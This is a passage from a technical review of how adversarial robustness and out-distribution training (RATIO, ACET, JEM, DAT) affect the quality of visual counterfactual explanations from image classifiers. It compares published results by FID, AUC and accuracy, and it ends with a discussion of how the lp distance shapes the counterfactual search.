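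Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at an $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255. For every pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that the two labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures. The classifiers matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

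The figure of about 50% comes partly from the design. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them and the average over the four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people throughout, but none did. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues had selected the pictures to divide robust classifiers, so the 67.3% figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary photographs.

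They also cite an experiment by Golan and colleagues that compared standard classifiers with robust ones on small images. People's judgements mostly agreed with the robust classifier's. Robust classifiers thus seem closer to human judgement than standard ones, while still using some visible features that people don't, or weighing them differently. The lettering that a counterfactual adds to an apple is one such feature. Adversarial training did not discourage the classifier from using it, because the lettering is large and easy to see.

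### The first demonstrations

In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised a classifier's gradient during training, and attacks on their digit and character classifiers then produced shapes that resembled the target class. Tsipras and colleagues mention this work as a forerunner of their own, which showed the effect on photographs. They first plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel, which looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then changed the images along the gradient, away from the correct class, much further than the networks had been trained to withstand. The $l_2$ distance was 40 on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with a training radius of 1, and 4.7 on CIFAR10, compared with 0.314. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for standard networks, but people could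 often take those from robust networks for pictures of another class.

They noted that training at the larger distances would be impossible because a change of that size can turn an image of one animal into an image of another, leaving no correct label to preserve. Training with the small radius was enough to make the networks rely on robust features.

These attacks could end in any class except the correct one. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) instead chose the target class and used a single robust network to edit images. They started from random blurs with roughly the colours and layout of a class, changed them to raise the network's score for that class, and got recognisable pictures of it. They also used this method to repair damaged photographs and turn sketches into realistic images. Their ImageNet network classified only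 45% of images correctly, so a classifier can be fairly inaccurate and still have learned what many classes look like.

They trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and used them to turn one animal into the other. This worked with an $l_2$-robust classifier, which gave horses stripes, but they had difficulty with $l_\infty$-robust classifiers. They attribute the difficulty to overly simple tasks, where a classifier can rely on the background and learn little about the animal. A background fills much of a photograph and takes a large change to replace, so robustness alone doesn't make a classifier prefer the stripes.

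Automatic measures of image quality can also be misleading here. The ImageNet pictures from Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when images are varied and a standard network classifies them confidently. By FID, their pictures were much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They explained the mismatch by suggesting that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the scoring network may have been overconfident.

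Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, were the first of these groups to present the altered images mainly as explanations. Much of their networks' robustness came from a penalty on how quickly the outputs change with the input, so the effect doesn't depend specifically on adversarial training. They changed a photograph of a sandwich towards several classes. The change towards "donut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and the change towards "horse" added legs and turned a textured area in the corner into a saddle. They fixed the size of the change in advance because the nearest decision boundary was sometimes too close for any feature to show. The budget form of the counterfactual search later followed the same logic.

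Woods and colleagues also compared these images with heat maps from two attribution methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. On a chest X-ray, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges of a lung nodule, which looks like a sensible basis for a diagnosis. An attack then changed the network's answer with invisible noise, and the noise had no clear relation to the highlighted region. They concluded that the heat map didn't reliably show what the answer depended on. But the network may still rely on the edges of the nodule and be easier to fool with changes elsewhere in the image.

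### Which robustness is enough

Boreiko and colleagues tested how much robustness a counterfactual needs, and in which norm, which striking examples alone can't show. They compared networks of the same architecture that had been trained differently. As in their comparison of CIFAR10 classifiers, they computed one FID for counterfactuals that start from test images and another for those that start from out-distribution images. For the 10,000 test images, the target was the class that all the compared classifiers together ranked second, so no classifier chose its own target. The out-distribution images came from ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside the classes, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. For these images, the target was the class ranked first.

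On ImageNet, the benefit of adversarial training is clear only when the evaluation includes out-distribution images. With the $l_{1.5}$ distance, a compromise between $l_1$ and $l_2$, a standard network had an FID of 9.4 on test images and an $l_2$-robust one had 8.4. On out-distribution images, the scores were 50.3 and 24.3.

The table gives their results for $l_2$ counterfactuals with a budget of 12. All six networks are ResNet-50s. "Multiple-norm" means that brief further training made the network robust in several norms at once. Accuracies are percentages, and robust accuracy is for $l_2$ changes of up to 2.

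| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID, test images | FID, out-distribution | FID, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 60.3 | 40.1 |
| $l_2$ | 57.9 | 45.7 | 8.4 | 22.8 | 15.6 |
| $l_2$, then multiple-norm | 57.5 | 44.6 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |
| $l_2$, then $l_1$ | 56.9 | 40.3 | 9.5 | 28.5 | 19.0 |
| $l_\infty$ | 62.4 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 34.9 | 22.0 |
| $l_\infty$, then multiple-norm | 57.6 | 44.5 | 7.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |

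The biggest difference is between the standard network and all the others. The $l_\infty$-robust network withstands few $l_2$ attacks, yet its average FID is far below that of the standard network. The counterfactuals improve further as $l_2$ robust accuracy rises, and the three networks at about 45% are practically equal.

$l_\infty$ training is probably weaker because it leaves out large changes to a small number of values, which the search can use. An $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4 brightness levels, whereas an $l_2$ change of size 2 spread evenly over only 1,000 of the 150,528 values moves each of them by 16 levels. The network was never trained to withstand such concentrated changes, so some of them may still raise the target's probability without making the image look like the target. Multiple-norm training covers these changes, and one further pass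 through the training images lowered the $l_\infty$ network's average FID from 22.0 to 15.6, the same as for $l_2$ training. Anyone who wants $l_2$ counterfactuals should therefore check that the network is robust in $l_2$, and can fix one that isn't with little extra computation.

It is harder to say how large the training radius must be. Boreiko and colleagues trained five small CIFAR10 networks with $l_2$ radii from 0.1 to 1 and computed $l_2$ counterfactuals with a budget of 2.5. Looking at examples, they found 0.1 too small, saw little difference between 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and noticed more artefacts again at 1. The average FID hardly reflects these differences, at 34.3 for a radius of 0.1 and between 31.4 and 32.3 for the other four. In a separate comparison, a standard CIFAR10 classifier of another design scored 69.7.

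The average FID combines two opposite trends. On test images, FID fell steadily as the radius grew, from 21.3 to 13.7. On out-distribution images, it was best at 0.25, with 44.7, and then rose to 50.1. Perhaps a more robust classifier needs larger changes before it becomes confident, so a fixed budget is no longer enough to turn an out-distribution image into a convincing one, but the experiment doesn't test this. FID also didn't match visual judgment for a network trained in $l_1$. Boreiko and colleagues thought its counterfactuals looked best among the networks trained in a single norm, but its $l_2$ counterfactuals had an average FID of 34.4, no better than those of the network with the radius that looked too small.

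The small differences are less surprising given the networks' robustness. Even the one trained at 0.1 classified 61.8% of images correctly under attack at 0.5, five times its training radius, and the best of the five reached 68.6%. All five are robust, unlike the standard ImageNet network. *MAGIC* makes use of this by training a "quasi-robust" classifier, with a radius small enough to keep accuracy high, and reports that the classifier's gradients show structure that a standard network's lack. Going from no robustness to a little therefore appears to matter most, although the judgement that 0.1 is too small is based on a few pictures, and none of these experiments locates a threshold.

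### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as the first column of the table shows. With $l_2$ training, ImageNet accuracy fell 18 points, from 76.0% to 57.9%, for networks from a 2019 software library. On CIFAR10 the loss was smaller and depended strongly on the radius. The network that Augustin and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.25 had an accuracy of 94.0%, about 2 points below their standard network, and a robust accuracy of 65.0% at 0.5. The accuracy of Boreiko and colleagues' small networks fell from 91.6% at a radius of 0.1 to 80.6% at 1. Since the pictures looked no better above 0.25, a developer who only wants counterfactuals has little reason to use a larger radius.

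Woods and colleagues gave up more accuracy on unaltered images. Their CIFAR10 network classified 68.4% of these images correctly, while an adversarially trained network from another group reached 90.9%. The Woods network was more accurate only against attacks that changed pixel values by more than about 3 brightness levels on average.

In the toy distribution, a robust classifier must lose some accuracy. This is less clear for real photographs, because people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training raised accuracy when they trained on only a few images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it as they added more data.

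Robust classifiers have become much more accurate since 2019. The four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied correctly classify 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered images. The best of them, a large transformer network called Swin-L, correctly classifies 62.3% of a sample of 1,000 images under a strong attack at an $l_\infty$ radius of 4/255. On CIFAR10, the leading entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, has 93.68% accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255. It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

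Today's best robust ImageNet classifier is therefore more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 in the table, but standard classifiers have also improved, and Swin-L is far larger than a ResNet-50. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers published between 2019 and 2024 with networks of the same architecture that had ordinary training. The robust classifiers averaged 73.1% accuracy, 8.5 points below their standard counterparts. The ten most robust averaged 77.9%, while the best standard classifier reached 91.0%. The 8.5-point gap is probably an underestimate, because for many architectures Bunzel used the standard accuracy from the original training recipe, although a better recipe exists.

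These recent ImageNet figures all concern $l_\infty$ robustness, which the ImageNet leaderboard ranks. Among the robust networks in the table, the one trained for $l_\infty$ robustness alone gave the weakest counterfactuals. Multiple-norm training fixed them but lowered that network's accuracy from 62.4% to 57.6%. A classifier chosen from the top of the leaderboard may need the same training to produce its best $l_2$ counterfactuals, and this could reduce its accuracy below the published figure.

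## Robustness on images from outside the training classes

An adversarially trained CIFAR10 classifier gives stable predictions under small changes to photographs of its ten classes, such as cats and ships, but its training loss doesn't cover photographs of other things, such as teapots. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so the classifier must still divide a probability of 1 among the ten classes, and it often gives most of it to one of them. Augustin and colleagues found that a small targeted change to such an out-distribution image can make an adversarially trained classifier highly confident in a class well before any feature of that class is visible.

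This can happen even if the training worked perfectly. In the earlier two-feature example, the visible feature A averaged +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and adversarial training produced a classifier that uses only A. Suppose an image has A = 3, which is five standard deviations above the average for dogs. Practically no dog looks like this, yet the classifier's confidence in "dog" is higher than for a typical dog. That confidence is justified if every image shows either a dog or a cat, but the training included no images that show neither. Augustin and colleagues cite a proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that networks built from the very common ReLU units become overconfident far from their training data.

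A user who sees a counterfactual labelled "cat, 0.97" will assume that the picture now contains the features the classifier uses to recognize cats. If the classifier can reach 0.97 without any of those features, that assumption is unjustified. The problem may also affect counterfactuals that start from ordinary test images. The perturbation budget is several times the training radius, so a search from a frog to a cat can pass through images that clearly show neither.

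### From outlier exposure to RATIO

The remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about out-distribution images. The loss for this is the same cross-entropy that ordinary training uses, with a different target:

$$L(p,\hat p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\log\hat p_j$$

For a training image of class *y*, the target *p* is the vector $\mathbf e_y$, which puts all the probability on *y*, so the loss is $-\log\hat p_y$. For an out-distribution image, the target is $\mathbf 1/K$, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 2.30, the lowest possible value. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 4.15.

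Outlier exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, adds this second loss to ordinary training:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[L(\mathbf e_y,\hat p_f(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[L(\mathbf 1/K,\hat p_f(x))\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of the training images and $p_{\text{out}}$ is that of the out-distribution images. The method lowers the classifier's confidence on the out-distribution images, but an attacker can find a very similar image on which the classifier is confident.

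Hein and colleagues introduced Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET) together with their proof. It applies adversarial training to the second term. Before each update, an attack searches the ball around each out-distribution image for the point where the prediction is furthest from uniform, and the update makes the prediction there more uniform. The original version penalised the highest log-confidence, but Augustin and colleagues found this harder to optimise and used the cross-entropy above instead.

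RATIO stands for Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution, and applies an attack in both terms:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i}L(\mathbf e_y,\hat p_f(z))\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_o}L(\mathbf 1/K,\hat p_f(z))\Big]$$

The radius $\epsilon_i$ applies to training images and $\epsilon_o$ to out-distribution images. The weight λ represents how often the classifier will receive out-distribution images in use, relative to images from its training classes. On CIFAR10, each training step used 128 images of each kind.

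For the small-image datasets, Augustin and colleagues set $\epsilon_i$ to 0.25 or 0.5 and $\epsilon_o$ to 1. They took the out-distribution images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The larger radius for these images requires a stronger attack, with 20 steps at first and 40 by the end of training, compared with 7 for the training images. If each attack step and each update counts as one pass through the network, RATIO needs roughly four to six times as much computation per training image as adversarial training alone.

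The radius of 1 is also close to the largest that makes sense. Augustin and colleagues saw class features appear in counterfactuals at a distance of 1.0 and questioned whether anyone should enforce robustness beyond that. The same concern applies to the out-distribution term. If an attack within the ball can give a teapot recognisable cat ears, the uniform target penalises the classifier for assigning "cat" a higher probability than other classes.

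ACET alone was difficult to train. The attack often failed to find the worst point in the ball, and the network gradually became less robust. ACET needed a smaller network on CIFAR10 and produced no usable classifier on CIFAR100. Adding adversarial training on the training classes seems to have stabilised the process, since RATIO trained reliably in every setting.

### Confidence and accuracy on CIFAR10

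Augustin and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well confidence separates test images from out-distribution images. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen out-distribution image. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. For the worst-case AUC, an attack first changes each out-distribution image by up to 1.0 in $l_2$ to make the classifier as confident as possible. Like the measured robust accuracy, the result is an upper bound on the true worst-case value.

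The out-distribution test images come from six sources, including house numbers, classrooms and pure noise. The table also includes JEM-0, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that learns to generate images as well as classify them. The number after a method is its training radius $\epsilon_i$. Robust accuracy is for $l_2$ changes of up to 0.5, and all values are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC | Worst-case AUC | Mean confidence on out-distribution images |
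|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| ACET (smaller network) | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| JEM-0 | 92.8 | 40.5 | 75.0 | 14.6 | 69.7 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 33.9 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 31.9 |

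A worst-case AUC of 1.6% means that the standard classifier is almost always more confident about an attacked out-distribution image than about a genuine test image. Outlier exposure hardly improves this AUC, although it gives one of the two lowest mean confidences on unaltered out-distribution images. Adversarial training at 0.5 raises the worst-case AUC to 57.4%, only slightly better than guessing, but the resulting classifier is worse than the standard one at recognising unaltered out-distribution images.

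RATIO trained at a radius of 0.25 has the same robust accuracy as adversarial training at 0.5, but its accuracy is 2.7 points higher and its worst-case AUC is 84.3%. When both are trained at 0.25, adding RATIO's second term lowers accuracy by half a point, raises robust accuracy by 5.5 points and doubles the worst-case AUC. A developer who wants trustworthy confidence estimates loses little accuracy by adding this term, though training takes longer.

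RATIO's worst-case AUC averages 84.3% but varies widely by image source. It is 99.8% for uniform noise, 73.5% for ImageNet pictures without the CIFAR10 classes, and 73.0% for CIFAR100. RATIO is therefore weakest on natural photographs from other classes. These photographs probably resemble unfinished counterfactuals more than noise does.

Low confidence on out-distribution images would mean little if the classifier also had low confidence on images from its own classes. Before calibration, RATIO's confidence on its own classes was much too low, because half of its training images had a uniform target, as if they belonged to no class. Its calibration error on a validation set was 26.1%. A temperature of 0.43 reduced the error to 4.6%, and the mean confidence of 33.9% was measured after this correction.

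Whether a classifier counts as calibrated therefore depends on the images used to test it. Augustin and colleagues also measured calibration without any correction on an equal mix of test images and randomly labeled out-distribution images. On this mix, the calibration error of the classifier adversarially trained at 0.5 rose from 1.1% to 24.2%, while RATIO's fell from 20.0% to 6.6%.

### Why the second term also helps on the training classes

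RATIO also raises robust accuracy, which is surprising because its second term contains no images of the classes to recognise. One of two explanations Augustin and colleagues offer is that training on out-distribution images trains the network not to change its confidence in response to irrelevant patterns, and that this effect carries over to the training classes. ACET supports this explanation. Its training attacked only out-distribution images, but the classifier still withstood 52.3% of attacks on CIFAR10 test images.

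The other explanation is that the out-distribution images reduce overfitting. An adversarially trained network often becomes less robust on new images towards the end of training because it has adapted too closely to the training images. Both terms of RATIO require the network to give a nearly constant prediction throughout a ball, so the out-distribution images may serve as additional training data for this. RATIO was most robust at the end of training, which is consistent with this explanation. For adversarial training, Augustin and colleagues kept the network from when its robust accuracy on the test set was highest, so RATIO's advantage doesn't come from comparing it with an overfitted network.

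Both explanations are plausible but remain conjectures, because no experiment has tested which is right. Researchers could try to tell them apart by giving an adversarially trained network the same number of additional images of its own classes and measuring how much of the gain remains.

Results on the other datasets only partly fit the first explanation. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, ACET's robust accuracy was 28.8%, and RATIO improved on adversarial training at the same radius of 0.25 by only 1.8 points. The researchers believe that Tiny Images contains too little that resembles house numbers, so the out-distribution task would be too easy for the network to learn much from it. But on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, ACET reached only 6.2% robust accuracy at a radius of 3.5, yet RATIO gained about 6 points over adversarial training at the smaller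 of the two training radii. If the gain came only from behavior learned on out-distribution images, ACET should have done better there.

### What the counterfactuals look like

Augustin and colleagues computed counterfactuals for CIFAR10 test images that every classifier in their comparison got wrong, using $l_2$ budgets from 0.5 to 3, and compared the pictures by eye. The counterfactuals showed ears and antlers on animals and wheels on cars and trucks. RATIO at 0.25 and adversarial training at 0.5 gave very similar pictures, although in one example only RATIO produced a realistic horse's head. To avoid choosing flattering examples, the researchers also showed 48 images drawn at random from the 70 that all the classifiers had misclassified.

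The confidence curves help to explain the similarity. As the distance from a CIFAR10 test image grows, the confidence of the two classifiers changes in much the same way. The curves differ mainly around out-distribution images, where RATIO's confidence rises more slowly. Searches for ordinary counterfactuals start from test images, so they may not reach the region where RATIO has most of its advantage.

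The SVHN counterfactuals provide better evidence that the second term can improve the image itself. Adversarial training at radius 0.25 produced many artefacts, while RATIO at the same radius produced clear digits, although the two classifiers had similar robust accuracies (63.0% and 64.8%). ACET also produced better digits than adversarial training at 0.25, with less than half its robust accuracy. However, adversarial training at 0.5 did well too, so either training on out-distribution images or using a larger radius can remove the artefacts.

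The researchers then started from out-distribution images and raised the confidence in whichever class the classifier already ranked first. On CIFAR10, the adversarially trained classifier again produced recognisable features, but it became confident before they appeared. RATIO's confidence usually rose as the features appeared. In two SVHN cases, the search found no image to which the ACET classifier gave high confidence. If no digit can appear within the budget, this is the right result, and the user learns that the budget is too small. With an overconfident classifier, the search would have returned an image labelled as a digit but containing none.

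RATIO doesn't guarantee this behaviour. In some CIFAR10 examples its confidence rose to 1.0 while nothing recognisable appeared, and in others it was already too high at the start. Changing a car into a truck was also uninformative with every classifier, because confidence in the target class could go from 0 to 1 with little visible difference.

The results on CIFAR100 were weaker. RATIO at 0.25 had an accuracy of 74.4%, about 7 points below the standard classifier, and a worst-case AUC of 54.5%. Its counterfactuals were often less distorted than those from adversarial training, but their overall quality was lower than on CIFAR10. CIFAR100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR10, and the network has to distinguish classes as similar as oaks and maples.

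Most CIFAR100 failures involved the classes "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man". Augustin and colleagues believe this is partly because Tiny Images contains many pictures of people. The first term rewards the network for recognising a woman, while the second penalises it for confidence near other photographs of women. The adversarially trained network also had trouble with these classes, so this contradiction is not the whole cause.

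Restricted ImageNet has images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the out-distribution images came from the ImageNet classes that its nine broad classes leave out. RATIO did far better on confidence, with a worst-case AUC of about 94% at the smaller training radius, averaged over five test sources, compared with 18% for adversarial training at the same radius. The two methods' counterfactuals, however, looked about equally good. Both methods often painted a half-transparent animal over the original picture or added several separate dog heads, and the classifiers could be extremely confident about such results. The researchers suspect that this happens because the $l_2$ distance favors many small changes.

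### Seven classifiers compared

Two years later, Boreiko and colleagues compared RATIO with six other CIFAR10 classifiers, this time with numbers for the quality of the pictures. They used $l_2$ counterfactuals with a budget of 2.5 and the same two FID scores as in their other comparisons. The classifiers were:

- BiT-M, an accurate network with ordinary training
- HenC, trained to cope with corruptions such as blur, without adversarial training
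- RST-s, trained only with random noise
- PAT, adversarially trained with a perceptual distance in place of an $l_p$ distance
- GU, the most $l_2$-robust CIFAR10 classifier at the time, which used extra training data
- GU+FT, the same network after multiple-norm training
- RATIO, a larger network than the one in the 2020 experiments, trained at a radius of 0.5

Accuracies are percentages, and robust accuracy is for $l_2$ changes of up to 0.5.

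| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID, test images | FID, out-distribution | FID, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | 97.4 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| HenC | 95.8 | 0.1 | 37.9 | 67.2 | 52.6 |
| PAT | 82.4 | 62.4 | 18.8 | 49.0 | 33.9 |
| RST-s | 87.9 | 71.4 | 10.3 | 50.7 | 30.5 |
| GU | 94.7 | 81.7 | 15.8 | 53.9 | 34.9 |
| GU+FT | 90.8 | 79.2 | 11.9 | 41.2 | 26.7 |
| RATIO | 94.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 26.0 | 19.1 |

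RATIO's out-distribution FID of 26.0 is less than half of GU's 53.9. GU is slightly more robust, but the difference in robust accuracy amounts to only 18 of 1,000 test images. On test images, RATIO's FID is close to that of GU+FT. These results are consistent with Augustin and colleagues' observation that training on out-distribution images matters most when the search starts from one of those images.

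A possible reason is that an overconfident classifier reaches a probability near 1 early in the search. Using the rest of the budget can then add almost nothing to the objective, so the objective no longer drives the search to complete the animal. With RATIO, the confidence should stay low until class features appear, so the search has to produce them to raise it. The comparison doesn't test this explanation. RATIO and GU also differ in network size and training data, so the second term may not account for the whole gap.

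RST-s and PAT show that robust accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of counterfactuals. RST-s, the noise-trained network, classified 71.4% of images correctly under attack, yet its counterfactuals barely differed from the originals. PAT's counterfactuals had strong artefacts despite a robust accuracy of 62.4%. A developer who picks a classifier by its robust accuracy should therefore look at some of its counterfactuals before relying on it.

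However, FID is also an imperfect guide. Boreiko and colleagues judged that RATIO, GU and GU+FT gave the best pictures of the seven, but GU ranks behind RST-s and PAT on average FID. The difference between 26.0 and 53.9 may therefore exaggerate how much better RATIO's pictures look.

RATIO's lead also depends on the distance used to limit the changes. For counterfactuals with an $l_1$ budget, GU+FT had a lower (better) average FID than RATIO, 31.5 compared with 41.1. GU+FT, unlike RATIO, was trained against $l_1$ changes. No classifier in the comparison combined multiple-norm training with training on out-distribution images.

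### The choice of out-distribution images

The test images may also favour RATIO in this comparison. Boreiko and colleagues illustrate the out-distribution case with a picture from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was used to train RATIO, but they don't state where the other out-distribution images for the CIFAR10 scores came from. If those also came from Tiny Images, RATIO had been trained to keep its confidence low around very similar pictures, unlike most of the other classifiers. The same concern applies to the examples in which Augustin and colleagues started from out-distribution images, because on CIFAR10 those images also came from Tiny Images, though from a part not used in training.

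The confidence results are less open to this objection, since most of the six test sources were quite different from Tiny Images. RATIO's confidence clearly stays low on new kinds of image, but it is uncertain whether its pictures are also better for them. Recomputing the FID with another source of images would settle this. Boreiko and colleagues used independent out-distribution images on ImageNet, but none of the classifiers they compared there had RATIO training.

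In 2020, the creators of Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive labels and images, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Anyone can still compute counterfactuals with an existing RATIO network, and RobustBench offers one. But a developer who wants to retrain the CIFAR10 classifier needs other out-distribution images, and the published figures don't show how well a classifier trained with them would work.

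The house-number classifier gained little from a collection that looked nothing like its training images, which suggests that replacement images should resemble them in style. The pictures of people on CIFAR100 suggest that the replacement images should also exclude the training classes, which gets harder as the number of classes grows. On Restricted ImageNet, the unused ImageNet classes met both conditions. A classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes leaves none unused, so the images have to come from elsewhere.

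*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) avoided the problem by using no outside images. Yin trained a separate small network for each of the ten CIFAR10 classes to distinguish images of that class from attacked images of the other nine. The classifier adds a constant to each network's score to make the scores comparable, then picks the class with the highest score. It was less accurate on unaltered images than a single adversarially trained network of similar total size (88.1% against 90.8%) but more robust (72.3% against 70.2%). Its counterfactuals had an FID of 37.9, compared with 43.7 for the single network's.

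Yin's classifier also scored better when the search started from random blurs, at 50.4 against 61.8 (lower is better). Training against images outside a class thus seems to improve the pictures even when those images come from the other classes. However, the number of networks grows with the number of classes, so Yin recommends the method for problems with few classes.

### Classifiers that also model the images

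RATIO teaches a network where to be unsure. A more ambitious approach is to teach it which images look real. JEM, the joint energy-based model behind JEM-0, does this with an ordinary classifier's logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training puts no constraint on their overall level. JEM uses this level to represent how plausible an image is:

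$$s(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)},\qquad p(x)=\frac{e^{s(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities of all images add up to 1, and −*s(x)* is the energy. Training raises *s* on real images and lowers it on images that the model generates by following the gradient of *s* with random noise added at each step.

Grathwohl and colleagues claimed that JEM doesn't classify nonsensical images with confidence, but Augustin and colleagues couldn't confirm this. JEM-0's mean confidence on out-distribution images was 69.7%, higher than the standard classifier's. Its AUC for uniform noise was 11.8%, which means it was usually more confident about noise than about real test images. JEM-0's counterfactuals showed some class features among strong noise patterns.

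Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, attribute the poor images and unstable training of such models to the noisy sampling, and replace it with an attack. They build on a method by Yin, Li and Rohde, which trained a network to separate real images from attacked ones. The new method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), starts from an out-distribution image and changes it step by step to raise *s*. The network then learns to tell the result from a real photograph. With σ for the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, the loss is

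$$-\,\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\big[\log\sigma(s(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{attacked}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(s(x)))\big]$$

and DAT adds the usual adversarial training loss for the training classes.

DAT's structure resembles RATIO's, as Yin and colleagues point out, but RATIO's second term lowers the confidence inside a ball around each out-distribution image. DAT's attack isn't confined to a ball, so it can take the image much further towards the training classes. Producing such an image is close to computing a counterfactual, and the network can learn to reject any flaw that distinguishes it from a real photograph. This is a more direct way to make counterfactuals realistic than penalising confidence.

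However, DAT doesn't directly correct the overconfidence that RATIO was designed to reduce, because its second term affects only the overall level of the logits. Suppose that a network with ten classes gives a teapot a logit of −2 for "cat" and −9 for everything else. Then σ(*s*) is about 0.12, so the network correctly treats the picture as probably not real, but the softmax confidence in "cat" is still 99%. A user would therefore need to check *s* along with the confidence. The method also learns only which images are possible, not how common they are.

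Yin and colleagues report that DAT works on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, where earlier classifiers of this type had failed, and that it generates images as good as those from VAR-d16, a specialised image generator. They also report that its counterfactuals look more realistic and show the target class more faithfully than those from classifiers trained only for robustness. DAT can start from an existing robust classifier, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the adversarial training.

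Their CIFAR10 experiments still use Tiny Images, but they also show that DAT can train from pure random noise, without any outside image collection, though image quality is somewhat worse. RATIO has no obvious equivalent, because its attack stays within a small distance of the starting image, so noise would still look like noise after the attack.

Other recent work does not consider out-distribution images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) models attacked versions of the training images together with the originals, and trains the network to give both similar energies. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals during training to improve the finished model's explanations. It cites the RATIO experiments as evidence that more robust models have more meaningful counterfactuals.

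## Choosing the distance and searching for the counterfactual

For the same classifier, a counterfactual depends on the distance used to limit changes to the image. Boreiko and colleagues took a photograph of a dung beetle that a robust ImageNet network had labelled "tiger beetle", and searched for "dung beetle" with three different distances. The $l_2$ search raised the confidence in "dung beetle" to 1.00 but also altered the background. The $l_1$ search raised it to 0.88 and gave single pixels extreme, unnatural colours. The $l_{1.5}$ search raised it to 0.99 with sparse changes, mostly on the beetle. When they turned a cougar into a cheetah, the $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$ images both reached 0.99, although the $l_2$ search had changed the whole picture. Confidence alone therefore doesn't show which distance gives the more readable explanation.

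### How the distance divides up the change

Near any image, the log-probability of the target class is approximately linear. Let $w_i$ be its gradient with respect to pixel value *i*. The best linear step is the change δ, no larger than the budget ε, that raises this approximation the most. If we ignore for now that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, its size at each value is, for *p* > 1,

$$|\delta_i|=\left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}$$

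and its direction follows the sign of $w_i$. The number μ is the same for all pixel values and makes the step use exactly the whole budget.

The exponent comes from how each distance measures a change. The budget limits the sum of all $|\delta_i|^p$ to $\epsilon^p$. Increasing the change to one value slightly raises the score at the rate $|w_i|$ and uses up budget at the rate $p|\delta_i|^{p-1}$. In the best step, the ratio of these rates is the same for every value, because otherwise moving some of the budget from one value to another would raise the score further.

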